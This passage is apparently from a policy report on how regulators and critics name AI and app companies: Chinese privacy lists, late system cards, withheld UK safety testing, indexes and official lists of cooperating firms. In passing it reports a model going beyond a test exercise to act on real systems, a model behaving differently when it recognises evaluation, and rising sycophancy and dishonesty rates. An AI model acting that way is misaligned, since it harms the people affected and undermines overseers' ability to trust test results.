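The second form of naming, the violation notice, starts with a laboratory test. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre published a list of 35 apps that had failed tests by a laboratory of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Two were well-known chatbots, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's Qingyan. According to MLex's *Chinese AI startup Kimi, Zhipu among 35 apps cited for data-protection violations* (2025), Kimi had collected personal data not directly related to its functions, and Qingyan had collected more personal data than its users had authorised.

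Zhipu could have complied by asking users to authorise more data collection, whereas Moonshot had to collect less data or show that it needed what it collected. The published summaries do not specify which data the companies collected, so outsiders cannot tell how serious either violation was.

The laboratory tested the apps between 16 April and 15 May 2025, using versions from the app store Yingyongbao, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi*. MLex reported the list on 21 May, six days after testing ended. For a list published in October 2026, the same laboratory finished testing seven weeks before publication. A shorter gap gives companies less time to respond or fix a fault before the public hears of it.

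Neither MLex nor the OECD mentions a deadline for correcting the faults. Other Chinese lists have set one:

- In 2019 an interagency group gave 30 apps, including the Bank of China's, 30 days, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Interagency Group Calls Out Apps for Illegally Collecting User Data* (2019).
- In 2021 the CAC gave 84 apps 15 days, as reported in South China Morning Post's *Beijing names and shames Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and 81 other apps*.
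- In another notice the CAC gave 33 apps 15 working days, according to Captain Compliance's *CAC Issues Public Notice on Personal Information Collection Violations in 33 Apps*.

In practice, developers named on the police laboratory's lists have until the retest to fix their apps. The laboratory retests the apps before the next list comes out, and app stores remove those that still fail. The table compares two of its retests with a similar check by Shanghai's telecoms regulator. The figures come from Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025), CCTV's *35款违法违规收集使用个人信息的移动应用被通报* (2026) and 国家网络安全通报中心's *公安部计算机信息系统安全产品质量监督检验中心检测发现35款违法违规收集使用个人信息的移动应用* (2026).

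| Results published | Tester | Apps on the earlier list | Still at fault and removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Shanghai telecoms regulator | 162 | 58 | 36% |
| July 2026 | Police laboratory | 40 | 11 | 28% |
| October 2026 | Police laboratory | 42 | 15 | 36% |

Developers had fixed the faults in about two-thirds of the apps by the time of these checks. This is stronger evidence of change than exists for most of the AI cases, because the tester rechecked every app on the list. However, the evidence covers only a short period, and a later version of an app could bring the fault back.

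Whether Kimi and Qingyan were among the successes is harder to establish. Neither appeared on the police laboratory's lists of July or October 2026, or among five apps that an industry association listed in August 2025 as having completed corrections. Those five were all for deliveries, used cars or tourism. These absences are weak evidence, because the laboratory seems to move from one kind of app to another. Its July list mostly covered transport and ticketing apps, and its October list mostly covered finance apps. Huanqiu's *违法违规收集使用个人信息 54款移动应用被通报* shows an earlier list made up mostly of parking apps. If nobody tested chatbots again, one could repeat its fault for a year without appearing on any of these lists.

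The 2026 lists also give only the number of apps that failed the retest and don't name them. An app that fixed its fault therefore stays on the public record as an offender, with no sign that it improved. Lists of corrected apps could provide what van Erp calls reintegrative shaming, but a list of five covers only a tiny share of the apps accused.

### What publicity adds to privacy law

The notices apply the Personal Information Protection Law, the Cybersecurity Law and other existing rules, and app stores carry out the threatened removals. After the industry ministry faulted one app, Apple's *Communication Message* warned the developer that the ministry would demand the app's removal from the Chinese App Store unless it complied by 20 April 2026. Such a threat can be made just as well in a private letter as on a public list.

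Publicity can still warn users and show competitors what inspectors are looking for. But the lists are now so common that most entries probably attract little attention. In August 2025 alone, five bodies named 303 apps, mini-programs and software components in new lists described by Bird & Bird. By July 2026 the industry ministry had published its 57th list, according to Xinhua's *违规收集个人信息、过度索取权限……这32款APP及SDK被通报* (2026). The operator of a parking app therefore has much more reason to fear being removed from app stores than being embarrassed.

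MLex and the OECD both named Kimi and Qingyan in their headlines and left the other 33 apps to the text. The developers of Kimi and Qingyan were competing for users and investment, so they had more to lose from the news, but there is no published measurement of their losses. In the cost model, the legal threat (L) probably explains most corrections, and publicity adds a noticeable R only for famous apps. The market reaction Zhang measured in the infant formula case is a poor guide to these effects because state media had accused a handful of well-known companies in that case, not dozens of apps at once.

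### The ByteDance labelling case

The CAC came closer to ordinary law enforcement on 28 April 2026, when it acted against three ByteDance products: the companion app Catbox, the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad) and the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina). According to Jiang, the products' inadequate labelling of AI-generated content broke the Cybersecurity Law and regulations on labelling and generative AI, and local regulators had already acted against the operators when the CAC announced the case.

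The targeting was much better than at the gala, because ByteDance controls whether its own tools attach a label. The public can also check for labels by making a video with the tools. But the CAC did not say how often labels were missing, so later testers would have no baseline for measuring ByteDance's improvement.

Publicity had little influence on any correction ByteDance made, because the duty and the penalties existed without it. It may have mattered more to other developers, who learned that the CAC was inspecting labels and was willing to name one of China's largest technology companies. Six weeks earlier, CCTV had not named any of the chatbots. The difference may be because there was no specific rule on GEO, but CCTV and the CAC are also separate bodies with different aims, and neither has published its reasons.

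### Which firms and harms state media can expose

The privacy lists include large and state-owned companies. The 2019 list included a state-owned bank, and the 2021 list included apps from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Legal Daily's *违法违规收集使用个人信息 40款移动应用被点名* (2026), a list from 3 December, names the national railway's freight app for collecting data without consent. A laboratory that tests one sector after another has less freedom to spare a firm than a television producer who picks a few stories for one evening, although officials still choose the sectors and what to test for.

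China Media Project argues that the gala's AI segment was part of a campaign coordinated from above. Four days before the gala, the *People's Daily* published a warning about AI by Miao Wei, a senior political adviser. It listed "model poisoning" alongside "value infiltration", a phrase associated with fear of Western influence. In December 2025, the Ministry of State Security had warned about models biased towards Western views. The shared vocabulary and the timing make coordination plausible but do not prove that anyone told CCTV what to broadcast. The harm to shoppers was real, and non-state journalists could have chosen the same story.

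State direction matters more for the stories CCTV is unlikely to run. China Media Project points out that Chinese models have built-in political bias. A user who asks about a sensitive event may get an answer shaped by the authorities, much as a shopper may get one shaped by an advertiser. CCTV can condemn the advertiser, but exposing political filtering would mean accusing the government that controls CCTV.

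The proposed remedies for poisoning could also strengthen state media. People in the news industry want the CAC to publish a list of approved sources for chatbots to prioritise. Wang Sheng, an executive at the *People's Daily*'s website, told *Beijing Youth Daily* that the gala was good news for the media, because models would give priority to carefully checked sources. His employer would benefit from such a system. The list might not stop GEO firms, since an employee of one told the newspaper that they already paid for articles on news sites, which chatbots rely on more than personal accounts. In that case, it would mainly make manipulation more expensive and make it harder for independent writers to reach chatbot users.

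Reporting outside the gala found the problem earlier and followed it for longer. The journalist with the fake cup found it first, the Bilibili creator tried a new product, and *Beijing Youth Daily* returned to the problem in June, although it too is a party-affiliated newspaper. CCTV reached a larger audience, and the large developers issued denials within two days of its broadcast. None of these accounts gives a failure rate for each named chatbot, as Reuters did for Grok and its rivals. Such figures would help users choose the chatbot that was hardest to fool, which would give its competitors a reason to improve.

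## Unpublished safety reports and withheld model testing in the US and the UK

A missing safety report has no obvious victim. Women could point to the pictures Grok had made of them, and Adam Raine's parents could quote his conversations with ChatGPT, but few users know whether a chatbot's developer has published its test results. The people who notice are researchers, specialist journalists, campaigners and a few legislators.

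The missing document is usually a system card, also called a model card, in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. No law in force in the US or the UK in 2025 required one. Leading developers had promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish such information, and they made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

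Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow once the model was generally available. TechCrunch published her answer on 3 April, and on 9 April Fortune reported that Google had apparently broken its promises to governments. Google published a six-page card on 16 April. An expert at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, called the card "meager".

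The press coverage probably led Google to publish the model card sooner. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not become generally available until June, so Google published the card two months earlier than Doshi had indicated. But Google had also started charging developers for the model in April, which made the experimental label harder to defend.

The best-known criticism was an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Time reported the letter on 29 August, four months after the card was published, so the letter cannot have prompted the card. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had examined Gemini 2.5. However, it told Time that AISI had received the model only after its release. Testing a model only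 after release is a more serious fault than publishing a card late, because the results cannot influence the decision to release.

Google documented its next major releases more promptly. It published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on the day of release, 1 August. In November, it released Gemini 3 Pro with both a model card and a separate report on the most severe risks. Deep Think came out before the parliamentarians sent their letter, so Google had already changed its practice by then.

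### Grok 4's missing system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card. About a week later, researchers at rival developers objected on X. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Both worked for competitors, and Marks conceded that other developers' practices had faults too. But anyone could check the accusation by looking for the document, so their motives mattered little. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results.

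On 20 August, 42 days after the release, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a framework for managing risks. It had promised the framework for May, and The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already pointed out the missed deadline. The researchers' criticism may have had more effect than the watchdog's because it came during a larger scandal, which began when Grok praised Hitler on X the day before Grok 4's launch. xAI also had a legal reason to prepare such documents, because the EU's first duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August, after the criticism but before the card was published.

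xAI kept up the practice for its next releases. Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November both came with a card.

### Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and the UK's testers

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for vetted users in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Earlier that year, Anthropic had included AISI's cybersecurity tests in its system card for another model, Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, and that AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model the same week.

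AISI testing had recently found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could go beyond a test exercise and take actions that affected real people and organisations. It did so in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 11 to 35 per cent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The rate does not apply to ordinary use, because the testers had left internet access on and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

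The missing British test of Mythos 5.1 also mattered to the public, because Anthropic offered the same underlying model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards. The test would have shown what Fable 5.1 could do if somebody got around those safeguards.

The *Financial Times* revealed the omission about a week after the release. The newspaper reported that similar US organisations had received access, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The decision caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The Cabinet Office's public statement contained no criticism and described AISI's collaboration with Anthropic as close and continuing.

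There is more evidence that Anthropic was following a US government request than that it was avoiding an awkward tester, although AISI had published its findings about Mythos 5 only four weeks before the release. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

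Stan does not date the request, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was already following it on 1 September. Anthropic's launch announcement suggests that it was, since it said that only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. The Astra test is evidence against this. If the policy covered every new frontier model, either US officials must have finished with Astra before AISI received it, or OpenAI had not yet been asked. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, but Stan mentions only Mythos 5.1.

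The US government also had power over Anthropic that the British government lacked. In June it had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users, whereas Anthropic gave AISI access voluntarily. In the cost model, the legal threat (L) therefore worked against the change that British critics wanted. To bring about that change, bad press in Britain would have had to outweigh the risk of another export ban.

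On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request, according to a Reuters summary in the Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and that he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together.

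Publicity may have helped by turning a private arrangement into a diplomatic problem. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only the US government would end up reviewing advanced AI. But the decisive pressure seems to have come from one government on another. Although newspapers had named Anthropic, it was up to the White House to lift the request.

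Anthropic released the next model in the series, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the model's system card, which includes a section on testing by AISI. That section is in the chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), not the chapter on cybersecurity. AISI had evidently regained some access, but a heading under alignment does not establish that it repeated the cybersecurity tests it had run on earlier models.

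Some outside testing had continued during the dispute. METR (2026), a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, the day before Politico's report. METR examined how far the model could automate AI research, so its work could not substitute for a British test of hacking ability. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before publication.

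### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

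The draft would also have preempted, or overridden, some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours, but the developers they examined could pay them.

Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing in the AI newsletter Transformer, objected mainly that evaluators would need no licence and that the government would find it much harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that unlicensed auditors would compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

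By 20 October Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the preemption passage, whose wording it called "not precise enough". It responded quickly, but its promise did not cover Hashim's main concerns, which were licences and the conditions for blocking a model. Redrafting a bill also takes a company almost no effort. Anthropic was probably more sensitive to this criticism than most firms would be, because it had built its reputation on calling for strict AI rules and the critics came from the community that had believed it.

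| Case | Fault made public | What changed | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 April 2025 | Six-page card 13 days later | Same-day cards for Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card on 20 August, 42 days after release | Cards with Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | By 9 September 2026 | US request to hold models back reportedly withdrawn by 11 October | AISI testing in the Mythos 5.2 system card |
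| Anthropic's draft bill | 16 October 2026 | Promise, within four days, to rewrite the preemption passage | Main objections outside the scope of the promise |

Both companies published the missing documents within six weeks and published cards with the releases that followed. Writing up tests takes little work if the company has already run them, and publishing a card late does not delay a product. C in the cost model is therefore small, so even the modest reputational loss that a few hundred specialists can inflict may exceed it.

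### The White House commitments study

Scorecards extend this kind of naming to groups of firms. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. The companies had made eight promises, including to test their models, protect them from theft and report on their risks. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published sufficient evidence of meeting it by 31 December 2024, and 0 if not.

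The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 per cent, equivalent to four. Apple signed in July 2024, 12 months after the first group. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership may have encouraged disclosure, but these companies are also large developers with staff to write reports and many critics who read them.

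Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model. The 16 companies averaged 17 per cent across the three indicators for this promise, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found insufficient public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. They acknowledge that a company may have good security reasons for keeping quiet. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend matching commitments to each company's role and stating in advance what evidence would show that a commitment has been fulfilled.

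The study has no baseline from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. It also leaves out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This is fair in one respect, because every company can raise its own score by publishing more, but it means the score measures disclosure, and a press report of rushed safety testing could not lower it. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, recounts one such report, in which the *Washington Post* said OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

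Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies technically met most commitments but often did so weakly. For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, but Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitment was so vague that excluding them arguably still complied with it.

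### The transparency and safety indexes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. In the first two editions, the indicators covered how a company built its model (including the data, labour and computing power it used), the model itself (including its capabilities and risks), and how the model was distributed and used.

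| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score | Comparison with the previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode (a research collaboration), 85 | Same indicators, but developers now supplied the evidence |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 | IBM, 95 | Revised indicators and a different group of developers |

The 21-point rise between the first two editions is the best evidence here that scoring firms makes them disclose more. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked developers for reports, and the developers disclosed new information on about 17 indicators each, on average. The companies would probably have disclosed some of this earlier if asked. The group of developers had also changed, so the averages do not follow the same companies.

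The fall of about 18 points by December 2025 is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer met 58 of the old indicators. The researchers then replace 40 indicators, of which it had met 35, with 40 harder ones, of which it meets 17. Its score drops to 40 even though it has withdrawn no information. The researchers concluded that transparency had declined, and some companies may well have become more secretive, but the averages alone do not show how much of the fall came from the harder test. Comparisons within an edition are safer. In 2025, xAI and the image generator Midjourney came joint last with 14 points each, even though xAI had published a card for Grok 4.

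The AI Safety Index is meant to assess companies' conduct as well as their disclosure. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a campaign group that in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, so it is not neutral. The institute gathers evidence on each company from public sources and a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades the company from A to F in several areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the overall grade is the average.

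| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C |
| xAI | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | | F | D |
| Alibaba | | | D- |

These grades are also a poor measure of progress, because the number of indicators went from 42 to 33 to 35 and the panel changed. Zhipu's fall from D to F and its return to D within a year could reflect the company's conduct, the new indicators or different graders. The ranking is steadier, with Anthropic first each time. xAI published its Grok 4 card and its risk framework between the two 2025 editions, but its overall grade stayed the same. No company got better than a D in either edition for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than today's.

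### Safer models or more paperwork

xAI's own cards show how publication and safety can come apart. The company reported a sycophancy rate, which measures how often a model goes along with a user's mistaken view, of 7 per cent for Grok 4 and 19 to 23 per cent for Grok 4.1, depending on the version. Its rate of dishonest answers on a standard test also rose, from 43 per cent to between 46 and 49. xAI disclosed the deterioration and released the model anyway. Two months later, Grok's image tools were undressing strangers on X.

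A detailed report can also leave out what readers most need to know. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines one problem in the system card for Mythos 5.2. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported signs that this recognition had influenced Mythos 5.2's choices in 43 per cent of its automated audits, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how far to discount the good results.

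Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about the tests for biological threats. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that this did not cross its next danger threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what figure would have. He also disputed the company's decision on the automation of AI research, partly by citing METR's published findings. Outsiders could not have made either argument without the documents, so the documents have some value even when they do not lead to changes in the model.

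Outside testing provides the strongest case for a direct safety benefit. AISI's work on Mythos 5 uncovered dangerous behaviour, which Anthropic investigated, publishing its analysis alongside an independent report in October. AISI also stopped enabling internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, which removed a risk that the tests themselves had created. A scorecard based only on whether a company reports outside tests would rate this exercise the same as a much shallower one.

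### Where law now requires disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, meaning one trained with a very large amount of computing power. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much they used outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

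Google and xAI would have had a legal problem if they had released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in this way in 2026. The law exempts giving a model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company could still try Google's defence, but the exemption would be hard to apply to a chatbot open to the general public. The fine is small for companies of this size. The law's main effect may be to give critics a fixed deadline and a definite breach to point to, since the 2023 commitments were vaguely worded.

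New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The preemption passage in Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden state laws of this kind.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. But much of the documentation, including the detailed safety reports promised by firms that sign the EU's code of practice, goes only to the regulator, so journalists and rival researchers still depend largely on what companies choose to publish or what California requires them to publish.

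None of these laws obliges a US developer to let AISI test a model before release. California requires a large developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but the developer can comply by reporting that it used none. Developers still give AISI access voluntarily, and that access also depends on the US government's goodwill. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

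## Official lists of cooperating firms in the EU and the UK

Governments can also put pressure on AI developers by praising those that cooperate. An official list of cooperating firms is a form of what Yadin calls "soft shaming", because readers can see which well-known firms are missing.

Yadin (2025), in *Colouring outside the lines*, discusses black, red, white and green lists. A blacklist usually names offenders, as the Chinese lists of apps that broke privacy law do, and a white list names approved firms. The other colours are used less consistently. Red usually signals danger, but Chinese agencies use "red list" for firms they consider trustworthy. Yadin focuses more on the lists' purpose, which is to affect companies' reputations and prompt stakeholders to act. Officials and lawyers often describe the lists as mere transparency or disclosure, but she argues, drawing mainly on Israeli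 examples, that the law should treat them as shaming.

A list of cooperating firms doesn't quite fit Yadin's 2019 definition of regulatory shaming, because the agency names only the firms that cooperate and readers draw their own negative conclusions about the rest.

That conclusion is more reasonable when few careful firms are missing from the list. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 developers are careless. If 90 per cent of the careful firms sign a code and 20 per cent of the careless ones do, 9 careful and 8 careless firms are missing. A missing firm then has a 47 per cent chance of being careless, compared with 10 per cent for developers in general. But if only half of the careful firms sign, perhaps because their lawyers dislike the wording, 45 careful firms are missing and the chance falls to 15 per cent.

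### Signatories to the EU's code of practice

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025. The code describes one way for developers of these models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and apply whether or not a developer signs the code. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the most capable models.

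Signing mainly affects how a developer proves compliance. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and said it would focus on whether they followed the code. Other developers would have to show compliance in their own way, for example by comparing their measures with the code's, and could expect more requests for information. The Act also lets the Commission take a firm's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

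Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn on 18 July that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He also pointed out that more than 40 large European companies had asked the Commission to pause the Act. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, responded with a legal threat more than a condemnation, saying that developers which did not sign might face closer scrutiny.

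xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. It described other parts of the Act and the code as harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions as overreach. When the Commission published the list on 1 August, it noted xAI's partial signature and said the company would have to show by other means that it met its transparency and copyright duties. Readers could therefore see which parts xAI had rejected, which is more informative than a missing name.

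The safety chapter requires a company to write a framework for managing severe risks. xAI published its framework on 20 August. Its signature was at most one of several reasons for doing so, because the company was also facing criticism over Grok 4 and the AI Act's duties had just taken effect.

The prospect of the list did not persuade Meta to sign the code or xAI to accept its other chapters before publication. Neither company had an urgent legal reason to do so, because the Commission could not fine developers under these rules until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025, such as Meta's Llama 4, had until August 2027 to comply. If either company had signed more of the code after the Commission gained its power to fine, the threat of fines would explain the decision at least as well as the list.

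Meta's reputation probably suffered little. It had explained its refusal in advance, many European businesses also disliked the rules, and few of its users choose a social network based on whether its owner has signed a code. The list also exposed firms unevenly. Apple and DeepSeek were missing from the first version too, but Meta got most of the attention because it had announced its refusal. The signatories included many small companies that few readers would recognise, and the Commission did not publish a list of every developer that could have signed.

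### Ten developers named by the UK's data regulator

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its own list on 8 October 2026. It named ten companies as having changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. All ten already had to follow UK data protection law, under which the ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

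The list came out of a programme to supervise developers of foundation models, the large models behind chatbots and other products. The ICO set up the programme in 2025 and chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO requires such companies, when they train models on personal data, to have a lawful basis for using the data, explain meaningfully what they do with it, let people exercise their rights over it, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk.

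Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* describes the changes at Anthropic and Apple. For the other eight companies, the table can list only the general kinds of change that Stan and Poireault report for the group.

| Developer | Change | Completed or promised | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Privacy policy for non-users explains why it processes personal data at different stages of model development | Described as "updating" | Privacy notice |
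| Apple | Documents will explain the purposes of processing training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters | Promised | Privacy notice and legal assessment |
| Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI | Clearer information, stronger ways to exercise data rights or tougher checks on safeguards | A mixture of both | Varies |

Anthropic's change matters to people who have never used Claude but whose names or writing may be in its training data. They have little reason to read an AI company's privacy policy, so a clearer one will help only those who look for it.

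Part of Apple's promise concerns its legitimate interests assessment, which records the company's reasoning for using personal data without consent. UK law allows such use if a company has a legitimate purpose, needs the data for that purpose, and people's own interests do not outweigh it. Companies usually keep these assessments private, so outsiders may be able to check only the other part of the promise, the privacy documentation. Apple also promised to describe its exclusion filters, but it did not promise to improve them.

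Neither change is a new technical safeguard. Tougher checks on safeguards, one of the ICO's general categories, are closer to one, but they improve a product only if the company fixes the weaknesses found. Poireault reports that the ICO is worried about people extracting training data from models, including passwords and email signatures, and a better privacy notice would tell people about this risk but wouldn't reduce it.

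A place on the list also doesn't certify that a company's training is lawful. The law gives extra protection to "special category" data, such as information about a person's health, religion or sexuality, and a developer that collects text from across the web is likely to pick some of it up. According to Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, none of the legal conditions for using such data fits model development neatly. Draft guidelines from the EU's data protection board would tolerate incidental collection case by case if:

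- the processing resembles what a search engine does;
- the developer did not mean to collect such data;
- it was genuinely hard to tell beforehand whether the data would be included;
- the developer takes measures to stop the data from spreading.

A clearer privacy notice does not meet any of these conditions. The ICO accepts that current training practices make compliance difficult, and has raised the problem with the government. A developer can therefore appear on the list while this legal problem is still unsolved.

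### Why X and xAI were missing

xAI was the eleventh company in the programme. Stan reports that the ICO paused its supervision after opening a formal investigation into Grok, which was still under way in October. Privacy Laws & Business gives the same reason for the absence of both X and xAI.

A reader who compared the 11 supervised companies with the ten on the list might have concluded that xAI had refused to cooperate. The ICO left xAI off the list for a procedural reason, and praising a company's cooperation while investigating it would have been awkward for a regulator. This is a weakness of naming by omission, because a list alone does not show whether a missing company refused to cooperate or is under investigation. The Commission avoided this problem by adding a note that explained what was missing from xAI's partial signature.

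### What publication added to private talks

The ICO had been pressing developers in public for more than three years before it named the ten. Its *Information Commissioner's Office response to the consultation series on generative AI* describes how it published questions for developers in April 2023 and began a five-part consultation in January 2024, which received more than 200 useful responses. *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, an ICO blog post published with the results in December 2024, criticises "a serious lack of transparency" in the industry, especially about training data. Criticism of a whole industry gives each company little reason to change before its competitors do. The ICO began supervising individual companies in 2025.

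The companies made their changes and promises before the ICO published the list, so the list could have influenced them only if they expected it. They had reason to expect it. GDPRLocal's *ICO Artificial Intelligence Data Protection Rules & Enforcement*, written before the announcement, mentioned the ICO's work with 11 developers. The ICO had also named cooperative companies in January 2026, when its *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) attributed changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta to the regulator's engagement. A company that did not cooperate could foresee being the only large developer missing from the next list.

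Fear of a fine or an order to stop processing data would also explain this behaviour. Knowing when each company agreed to change would help to distinguish between the two explanations. If most of the promises came in the last few weeks before publication, the list probably had some influence. If they came steadily from 2025 onwards, the private talks and the legal threat behind them account for most of the change.

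An earlier case suggests that talks between a company and a regulator with legal powers can achieve more than new documents. LinkedIn stopped training AI models on its UK users' data in September 2024 after the ICO raised concerns. The pause immediately kept their data out of new training, which an updated policy does not do. RPC's *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training* expected LinkedIn to resume training only after more talks, possibly in a different form. The ICO wanted companies in this position to make it simpler for users to object and to explain the training in plain language.

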